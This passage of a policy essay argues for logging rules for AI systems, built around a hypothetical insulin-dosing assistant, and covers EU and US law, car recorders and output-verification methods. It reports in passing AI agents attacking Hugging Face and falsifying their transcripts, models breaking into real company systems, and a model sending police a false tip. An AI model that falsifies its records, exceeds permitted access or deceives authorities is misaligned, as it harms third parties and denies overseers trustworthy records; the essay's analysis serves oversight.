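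Many later overdoses could fall outside the rules too. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly later. According to the recitals, a system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model is sold. A developer that sells one copy of its assistant in July 2028 could therefore sell identical copies to 500 more hospitals in 2030 without adding a log. The exemption helps AI developers less than makers of lifts, because developers replace their models often and a new model is probably a significant change. It also ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals.

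The Commission could narrow the logging duty further. By August 2027 it must decide which of the Act's requirements to limit for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. It may limit Article 12 and the developer's duty to keep logs, but not the hospital's duty to keep them. The hospital's duty is of little use if the assistant produces no log. Medical device law has no general rule that software must record its outputs, so the Commission would struggle to show that this law protects patients equally well on this point.

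The 2026 amendments also took machinery out of the AI Act's main rules and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a similar change for medical devices. If it is adopted, the insulin patient's right to a log will depend on how closely the new medical rules follow Article 12.

### Who keeps the log and who may read it

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires developers to keep logs, and Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law is the most likely to set a shorter period.

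Control is easy to determine if one company does everything, but many products involve several. Suppose the developer of the dosing assistant rents its language model from a larger AI company. The seed and the batch size are then on the larger company's servers, outside the developer's control. Under the amended Act, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs to comply. The developer could ask for seeds in that agreement, but the supplier could refuse because Article 12 does not clearly require them.

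Regulators can ask the developer for its logs, but the AI Act gives the patient no such right. The patient can instead seek a court order for disclosure under the 2024 product liability directive, or make an access request under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of their own personal data, normally within a month. An access request costs nothing and does not require a lawsuit, so it is probably the better place to start. It should produce the order and the dose the assistant wrote, if anyone has kept them, but probably not the model's settings.

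For some AI systems, the EU's AI Office can order a company to keep all the data needed to check its compliance with the AI Act. This power covers products such as chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model, but not AI in medical devices. The AI Office may use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not simply pass a chatbot log to an injured user. But its order would at least preserve the log until a court could ask for it.

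### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73, as published on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires a developer to report a serious incident as soon as it finds a causal link with its system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due no later than 15 days after the developer learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died, or two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The "reasonable likelihood" wording suits irreproducible failures because a developer cannot delay its report until it has made the system fail again.

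Article 73 also protects evidence. The developer must investigate, and it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later efforts to find the cause, unless it has first informed the authorities. This should stop a developer from quietly retraining the assistant the day after an overdose. But the protection is fairly weak, because Article 73 no longer prevents the change once the developer has told the authorities, and it may not cover routine updates unrelated to the investigation.

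These rules mostly don't apply to the insulin overdose, because Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights when the product is a medical device. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that companies report harm to health under medical device law instead. The patient loses little, because the EU's medical device rules set similar deadlines and contain nearly the same ban on altering the product.

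The hospital's duty may help the patient more. Article 26 requires a hospital that identifies a serious incident to inform the developer immediately. The Commission's 2025 draft guidance interprets this as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing. The exception for medical devices limits what companies report to the authorities and, as worded, does not affect this duty. In the earlier example of a log deleted after 30 days, a warning from the hospital on 2 March would have given the developer four weeks to save the log. The developer would then have had no good excuse for losing it.

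Sources disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. The 2026 amendments postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 73 is in the ninth, so Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The bank's view is more convincing because the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which systems a developer would have to report on.

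Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

If the assistant counts as a medical device, an American patient would rely on the reporting rules for those devices. A hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten working days when a device may have contributed to a serious injury, and the manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days. The FDA publishes many of these reports, so the patient's lawyer can search them for other tenfold errors. The reports would help show that the developer knew about the problem, but they would rarely explain a particular error, because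 nobody has to attach the text that the software received.

### What cars record

Recording rules are most detailed for cars, where the same dispute about whether a person or a machine caused the harm has arisen for years.

| Rule | What the car records | How long the data lasts | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorders (49 CFR Part 563) | Speed, accelerator, brake, seat belt and airbag data around a crash | Until another event overwrites it, unless an airbag has deployed, which locks the data | The owner, and others with consent or a court order, with a few exceptions |
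| UN Regulation 157, for cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane | Each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, makes an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a severe failure | About six months of typical use, after which new entries replace the oldest | Whoever national law allows |
| German Road Traffic Act, for automated cars that still need a driver | Time and position when control changes hands, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when a fault occurs | Six months, or three years after an accident | The authorities, and anyone who needs the data for an accident claim |

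The American rule does not require carmakers to install a recorder, but nearly all new cars have one, and the rule specifies what data it must save. Recorders originally had to cover the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 the road safety regulator NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second, which will give investigators about 200 readings of a car's speed instead of about ten. The change applies to most new vehicles from September 2027.

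Recording more readings will not show why the software acted as it did. In the Tesla case, an event data recorder could show when the driver braked, but not what the car had detected. That information came from the snapshot, which the American recorder rule did not require Tesla to make.

A recorder can also repeat the error that investigators are looking for. A car's recorder saves the accelerator pedal position that the car's computer received. If a faulty sensor in Ida St. John's Camry had signaled that her foot was on the pedal, a recorder would have shown the same thing. A log inside the dosing assistant has the same weakness. If another hospital program changed the 4 to 40 before the order reached the assistant, the log would show that the assistant received 40 and copied it correctly. To find the source of the error, the patient would need a record from an earlier point, such as the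 doctor's keyboard.

UN Regulation 157 covers less of the car's motion, but its data storage system is mainly there to establish whether the driver or the car was driving at a given moment. A comparable record in a hospital would show whether the assistant or a nurse entered the 40, without showing how the model works. The regulation also requires each entry to identify the software version, so engineers can at least test the right one. But the entries contain no camera images, list of detected objects or planned route. If a car steered into a barrier, they would show that the system was in control but not why it steered there.

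Germany requires more from vehicles that need no driver. Under a 2021 law, their owners must store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration, weather conditions, the state of the software and commands from outside the vehicle. They must store it after accidents, near misses, unplanned swerves and malfunctions. The record of near misses is useful for rare failures because a car may swerve for no reason many times before it hits anyone, and a court could use those swerves to estimate how often the fault occurs. But the data mostly cover motion and equipment, so an expert would still have to infer what the software had identified in front of the car.

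NHTSA also collects crash reports under a standing order first issued in 2021. The order covers self-driving systems and the more advanced kinds of driver assistance, and applies if the system was running within 30 seconds of the crash. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly.

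NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the description of the crash as confidential business information, and Tesla has often done so. The reports also omit miles driven, so a lawyer can use them to show that a car has crashed in the same way before, but not to calculate a failure rate. The order requires companies to report what they know about a crash, but it doesn't specify what the car must record.

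### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two American states have passed reporting laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

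The insulin overdose would almost certainly not qualify under SB 53. The law covers theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The overdose doesn't count as a loss of control either, because the model wrote one wrong digit while doing its assigned job.

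Even a qualifying report would give an injured person little information. It need only contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline makes it more likely that short-lived records will still exist when the state first asks about them. Understandably, neither law requires developers to log a model's ordinary outputs, since both are meant to warn governments about disasters, not to help individuals sue.

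### Technical standards for logging

Article 12 of the AI Act does not specify what most logs must contain, so a technical standard could settle much of that question. Under the Act, authorities presume that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the EU has requested from the European standards bodies and listed in its Official Journal.

Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The others, including the one for logging, were still in development.

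The European bodies plan to base the logging standard on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard whose draft went to national standards bodies for a vote in 2025. It describes logging functions that AI systems should share and a common structure for log entries, and it is meant to work with a company's risk management. With a common structure, experts could compare logs from the assistant, the hospital's other software and the model supplier without first decoding three formats.

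If the developer's own risk assessment determines which events to log, a developer that never considered tenfold dosing errors may not record the data that would reveal one. The developer might then satisfy the regulator by following the standard, even though the log available to the patient omits the dose.

### Six months of logs and three years to sue

Suppose the overdose happens on 1 March 2029, when the AI Act's logging rules apply to the assistant. The developer and the hospital could delete their logs on 1 September 2029 if six months is an appropriate period and neither expects a lawsuit. The 2024 product liability directive gives the patient three years to bring a claim, until at least 1 March 2032, so the logs could be missing for 30 of those 36 months.

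The gap may be longer, because the three years begin only when the patient knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. A patient told only of "a medication error" might not learn for two years that software wrote the order, and could then sue as late as 2034. The directive's final limit is generally ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

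Other time limits for suing are also much longer than six months. England generally allows three years for injury claims, but a child's three years begin at 18, so a four-year-old who receives the wrong dose could sue the hospital for negligence until age 21. California allows two years for most injury claims. No US federal law sets a minimum period for keeping an AI system's logs.

The patient's lawyers can argue that six months is only the minimum. The AI Act requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for a tool that can injure people, that period should arguably last as long as an injured person can sue. The developer will answer that data protection law forbids companies to keep medical data longer than necessary. That answer is weak when the data concern an order that injured someone, since the GDPR allows companies to keep data they need for legal claims.

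Germany's rule for automated cars already allows for such claims by extending the six-month retention period to three years after an accident. Even three years can be slightly too short, because German time limits for suing usually run until the end of the third calendar year after the victim learns of the claim. After a crash on 1 March 2026, a victim who knew the facts at once could sue until 31 December 2029, but the car's data would be due for deletion on 1 March 2029, ten months earlier.

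Other records of the overdose last much longer. German hospitals must keep patient files for ten years after treatment, and the AI Act requires developers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market, but not a working copy of the model. A patient who sues in the third year may have the chart showing 40 and several hundred pages on how the developer designed the assistant, but not the log or the model that could connect the two.

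## What regulators should require AI systems to record

The EU's AI Act lets developers and standards bodies decide most of what a log contains. A regulator that wanted to be more specific could start with what the insulin patient has to prove and identify the records that would prove it. Some of those records cost almost nothing to keep, but others are expensive or expose private conversations, so a dosing assistant and a general chatbot need different rules.

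### Five layers of a useful record

The system has to save everything the model received and wrote, because without that record nobody can show what happened and the other records are of little use. For the dosing assistant, that means the doctor's order, the chart entries, the developer's hidden instructions, any replies from databases and the finished medication order, each with a timestamp. If the record shows that the assistant received 4 and wrote 40, nobody can blame the error on a nurse typing the wrong number. An expert can also run a dose check on the saved order.

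The patient also has to show which product made the error. That requires a record of the exact model version and settings, and a preserved copy of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, which costs about $40 a month to store at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte. The developer would need suitable chips to run the old model again, but only if somebody sued.

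The seed and the token probabilities show how likely the output was. The server should save the probabilities even though an expert who has the weights and the full input can calculate them afterwards, because a recalculation only shows what a properly working server would have done. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions a fault in Anthropic's servers that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the software from picking the most likely tokens. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The saved probabilities would help an expert tell whether such an error came from the model's scores or from the step that picks a token.

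Replaying an output exactly requires either a record of the serving conditions, such as batch sizes and chip types, or a deterministic mode that was on when the system produced the output. A jury would find a replay more persuasive than any other evidence, but the patient can often do without one because the saved order already shows the 40. Because deterministic modes slow a system down, regulators should require them only for outputs that can injure someone.

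A court needs a reason to trust the record, and a developer can provide one by adding to each log entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes an entry, it will no longer match the hash in the next one, and hiding the change would mean rewriting every later entry. If the developer also sends the latest hash to an outside body every hour, a rewritten log would not match the hashes that body holds.

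Hashes do not help if an entry was false from the start, and some AI agents can now falsify their own records. The evaluator METR studied the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small-scale falsification. Regulators should therefore require logs to come from a separate program that the AI system cannot alter.

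### What the storage costs

Suppose that an interaction, including the chart and the instructions, takes 2,000 tokens. A computer can store each token as a four-byte number, so the text fills 8 kilobytes. Saving the 20 most likely candidates for each token takes another four bytes per candidate for its identity and two for its probability:

20 candidates × 6 bytes × 2,000 tokens = 240 kilobytes

A million such interactions need 8 gigabytes for the text and 240 gigabytes for the probabilities. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storage costs 16 cents for the text and $4.80 for the probabilities. A hospital with 200,000 orders a year would have about 500 gigabytes after ten years, which would cost about $10 a month to store.

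The figure for probabilities is too high for most uses, because the system needs to record them only for the tokens the model wrote. If the medication order is 50 of the 2,000 tokens, its probabilities take up 6 kilobytes instead of 240.

A popular chatbot might handle a billion interactions a day. Storing six months of their text would cost about $29,000 a month, and adding all the model's output probabilities would raise that to nearly $900,000. Agents that download web pages and images need far more space. Even so, a company operating at this scale can afford to store the text, so the cost of storage is not a good objection to keeping it.

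### Checking a logged output on a different machine

Suppose the log records that version 3.1 of the assistant wrote 40, and the developer replies that version 3.1 would never have done so with those settings. An expert cannot settle the dispute by rerunning the order and checking for identical text, because different machines round numbers differently. The DiFR method (short for "divergence from reference"), published in November 2025, allows for these differences.

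The expert loads a trusted copy of the model, with the recorded settings and seed, and feeds the whole recorded text through it in a single pass. At each position, the expert combines the model's scores with the random numbers that the seed produces to work out which token the software should have picked. The expert then measures how far the recorded token fell short of being picked, a gap that is zero if the two tokens match. The expert compares these gaps with those between machines known to run the model correctly.

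In the insulin example, "units" covers every draw up to 0.9999 and "0" covers the rest. What the expert concludes depends on the draw that the seed gives:

- With a draw of 0.99995, the trusted copy also picks "0", so the log is consistent with an unlucky draw.
- With a draw of 0.99989, the copy picks "units", but only just, and rounding could explain the difference.
- With a draw of 0.5, rounding could not plausibly explain the "0". The expert should look for a different model, a server fault, a flipped bit or an altered log.

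Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested a slightly different way of drawing tokens, but they also give a version of their method for this one. They collected about a million tokens for each setup across three open models. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between the server and the checker. With 300 tokens, the method could tell almost perfectly whether a server was secretly running a cheaper copy of the model with its weights compressed to four bits. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. On one model, the method could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 only when the servers used the same chips.

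A single medication order is too short for this check, because the method tests a large batch of text as a whole. An expert could instead check 100 orders from the same server on the same morning, about 5,000 tokens in total. If they pass, the server was probably running the version the developer says it was, and the expert can then look at the gap for the single "0".

For short outputs, the same researchers offer another option, in which the server saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it runs. With these fingerprints, two tokens were enough to detect the four-bit copy. For a subtler change, the fingerprints took between 0.3 and 7 bytes per token. They work without a seed, but they cannot show that the software picked the token properly, and nobody can create them after the accident.

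Both methods require the model's weights, so an outside expert can check an open model's output without help but needs the developer's cooperation or a court order to check a closed model's. If the developer has deleted the weights, neither method works, which is a strong reason to require developers to keep them.

### The sensor fault on Qantas Flight 72

Investigators can learn a lot from a good record even when they cannot reproduce the failure. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose down, throwing most people who were not wearing seat belts to the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

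One of the three units that supplied data to the flight computers had begun to send false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit worked normally after a restart, and investigators never reproduced the fault. They examined software bugs, temperature, vibration and radio interference and found each an unlikely trigger. They could not determine whether a high-energy particle had hit a chip. The fault had occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation.

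But the flight recorder had saved both the false values and the aircraft's movements, and these records revealed a second problem. The flight computers had reacted to spikes in the reported angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When one reading looked wrong, the software replaced it with a stored value for 1.2 seconds, but it could not handle another spike that arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. Airbus redesigned that part of the software, although nobody knew why the sensor unit had failed.

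The insulin patient could make the same kind of argument, using the recorded order to show that the software around the model should have stopped it, even if nobody ever learns why the model wrote 40. The comparison works less well for the model itself, because engineers can read the flight computers' rules but can't read a model's weights the same way.

The case could also help a manufacturer's defence. The ATSB found that the software's weakness had affected only one flight in over 28 million flight hours, which was within the limits that regulators allowed for an accident of this severity. A record can therefore reveal a weakness without proving that the design was defective. The investigation took more than three years, while the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months.

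### Logs that nobody reads

AI companies already keep detailed records of some agents, and these records have proved useful. METR used about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages to work out the order of events in the attack on Hugging Face, how the agents coordinated and what reasons they gave for joining in. It did not have to reproduce the attack. But reading the records was harder than storing them. METR had to rely on AI systems that often made mistakes, and it used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits.

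Saved transcripts can also show whether an outcome was typical. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. In one, a model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. When researchers reran the model from saved points in the transcript, it usually carried on attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck. The insulin patient's expert could rerun the saved context in the same way. If a third of the reruns produced 40, the developer would find it hard to argue that the error was a freak event.

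Courts should be careful with the reasons a model writes down. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, the company thought it should not have made such a strong claim based on Claude's own statements.

Logs are of limited use if nobody reviews them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a model that submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company found the tip in its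 test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it might never have found the tip.

Searching late is also unreliable. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but a scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed it because some relevant files were left out. Anthropic found the incident in August, then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

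Regulators should therefore require developers to review logs as well as keep them. This would be easy for the dosing assistant. Each night, a program could compare every typed dose with the dose in the finished order and report any mismatches. A hospital with 200,000 orders a year has about 550 a day, so staff could look at every mismatch the next morning, well before anyone deleted the log.

### Making a missing log count against its owner

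An expert group that advised the European Commission proposed "logging by design" in 2019. Producers would have to build a logging function into a technology if logs are typically essential for finding out whether one of the technology's risks caused the harm. The duty would apply only where logging was proportionate, considering its cost, the size of the risk and other people's rights. If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume the facts that the log was needed to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise. An operator that had to pay because the product had no logging function could reclaim the money from the producer.

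This would remove the reward for deleting logs. In the earlier example, the assistant injured 45 of 100 patients, and the developer saved $4.5 million by deleting every log on a timer. Under the group's proposal, a developer without logs could have to pay all 100 patients a total of $10 million, so keeping the logs would save it $5.5 million.

The presumption would cover only what the missing record would have shown. If the developer saved the order and the dose but not the seed, a court might presume that a better-trained model would have written 4, but not that the developer was careless. This makes the proposal more precise than a general presumption of defect. It would also help the patient prove that the assistant wrote the 40 at all, which the EU's 2024 directive leaves to the patient.

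The main objection is that a developer could lose its logs in a fire and then pay for 55 errors that other people made. For a dosing tool, that risk seems acceptable because a second copy of the logs costs a few dollars a month. Applying the same rule to a chatbot company that deleted a conversation at the user's request would be unfair.

### Retention, testing and access

The simplest improvement is to keep records longer. A developer could keep the complete record for six months, then only the text, version and settings until the patient's time to sue runs out. Ten years of text from the hospital's orders would take 16 gigabytes. The developer should keep the complete record of any order that someone reports as harmful.

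Regulators could also require developers to measure failure rates before release. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 60,000 test orders without an error to show that its assistant gets fewer than 1 in 20,000 wrong. It could use old orders with known correct doses. Measuring separate rates for typed, dictated and handwritten orders would show whether the assistant does worse on one type, which an average can obscure. A court would also have the figures it needs to infer fault or estimate causation.

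Such tests miss failures that nobody thought to test for. Airbus's reviews and simulations did not find the weakness in the A330's software, and Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could measure the problem. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent. Regulators should therefore make developers update their tests after every serious incident.

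Independent investigators would reduce reliance on what a company chooses to look for. METR had access to OpenAI's offices and data only because OpenAI invited it. Its researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days there, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A company under pressure may not offer all of that, so a regulator would need the power to demand it.

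Injured people also need a right to see the record without suing first. At present, companies can refuse even politicians. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter that Anthropic had not released the security incident logs he had requested. A patient's claim is stronger in one respect, because it is for a single record about their own treatment.

### Privacy, trade secrets and small firms

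Privacy is the most serious objection to logging, but it applies much more to chatbots than to the dosing assistant. The hospital already keeps the patient's chart for years, so a log of one medication order adds little sensitive information. Chatbot users discuss their marriages, illnesses and crimes, and a thief or an overeager official could exploit a permanent archive of those conversations. People raised this objection when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats.

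A chatbot company could instead give each user a copy of the conversation and keep only its hash, which takes 32 bytes and does not reveal the text. If the user later sued, the court could check the copy against the hash. This might fail if a chatbot's answer led a user to injure someone else, because that user would have a strong reason to delete the conversation and the victim would have no copy.

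Records can also expose trade secrets. METR could publish at most thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning because OpenAI wanted to protect its intellectual property, and token probabilities can help a competitor copy a model. These risks justify limiting who can read the records, which courts can already do, but regulators should still require them.

The cost to small firms depends on engineering rather than storage. Suppose a logging system costs $100,000 a year to build and maintain. A vendor that handles 20 million orders a year pays half a cent per order, while one that handles 200,000 pays 50 cents, more than twice the $0.20 cost of the dose check. Regulators could reduce the difference by publishing free logging software that uses a standard format. They should also require each record from the company that holds the information, so that a small vendor that rents its model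 doesn't have to save the seed or the weights.

### When developers would rather not know

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, a problem that better logs alone cannot solve. He finds this especially worrying because society depends on the same developers to discover those risks, and he doubts that any change to liability rules could adequately fix it.

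In the insulin case, the developer has an incentive not to search its logs. Suppose it searches and finds ten overdoses that hospitals had blamed on nurses. If it tells the hospitals, it could face ten claims of $100,000 each, whereas it may face none if it never searches. There is some evidence that outside investigators face a similar pressure. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

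Requiring developers to keep logs partly answers the objection, because they can no longer choose whether the evidence exists. Requiring them to review the logs answers more of it, because a developer that skips the nightly comparison then breaks the law, whether or not the comparison would have found anything.

Legislators could also protect a company's analysis of an error from use in lawsuits without protecting the underlying facts. In the United States, people suing over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would let engineers write frankly about why an error happened, while an injured patient could still obtain the log. But internal analyses are sometimes the best evidence that a company knew about a danger, so any protection should cover only work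 done after an incident and reported to a regulator.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published damaging findings in 2026 without such protection, which suggests that the discouraging effect does not always prevent disclosure. But California sued OpenAI less than three months after METR's report appeared, and other companies may conclude that openness is expensive. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before any harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers are investigating properly. That seems right for dangers nobody yet understands, because a logging rule cannot specify which new experiments a developer should run, and a court can hardly presume the result of an experiment that nobody thought of.

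### Two minimum packages

The following minimum requirements would suit a dosing assistant and a general chatbot.

| | High-risk uses, such as insulin dosing | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Input, full context, output and tool results | Keep until the time to sue runs out | Keep for six months, unless the user deletes them or reports serious harm |
| Version, settings and seed | Keep for every request | Keep for every request |
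| Model weights | Keep until the time to sue runs out | The same |
| Token probabilities | Keep for the tokens the model wrote | Not required |
| Exact replay | Deterministic mode, or a record of serving conditions | Not required |
| Tamper-evidence | Linked hashes, with copies sent to an outside body | A hash that the user can check |
| Review | Automatic comparison of every order | Samples, and searches for signs of serious harm |
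| Failure rates | Published for each version and type of order | Published for named dangers, such as encouraging suicide |
| If the record is missing | The court presumes what it would have shown | The same, but only if someone had reported the harm before the company deleted it |

The stricter package makes sense for dosing partly because the injured person never uses the assistant. A chatbot user can save a conversation, but the insulin patient does not see the assistant's order and may not know the assistant exists. A program can also check every dose automatically, but not every piece of advice from a chatbot.

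Both packages require the weights, because one copy of a model serves all its users and contains no log of their conversations. The seed and the version number each add at most a few bytes to a record. The light package therefore still lets an expert score a conversation if the user or the company has saved it.

Some uses will fall between the two. A doctor might ask a general chatbot to convert a handwritten insulin order, and the chatbot company may not know that the answer will go into a chart. The stricter duties should depend on who knows about the use. If the hospital has approved the chatbot for medication orders, it should save the full exchange and choose a supplier that can provide the rest of the record. If the doctor used a personal account without permission, the lighter package applies, and the best surviving record may be the conversation on the doctor's phone.
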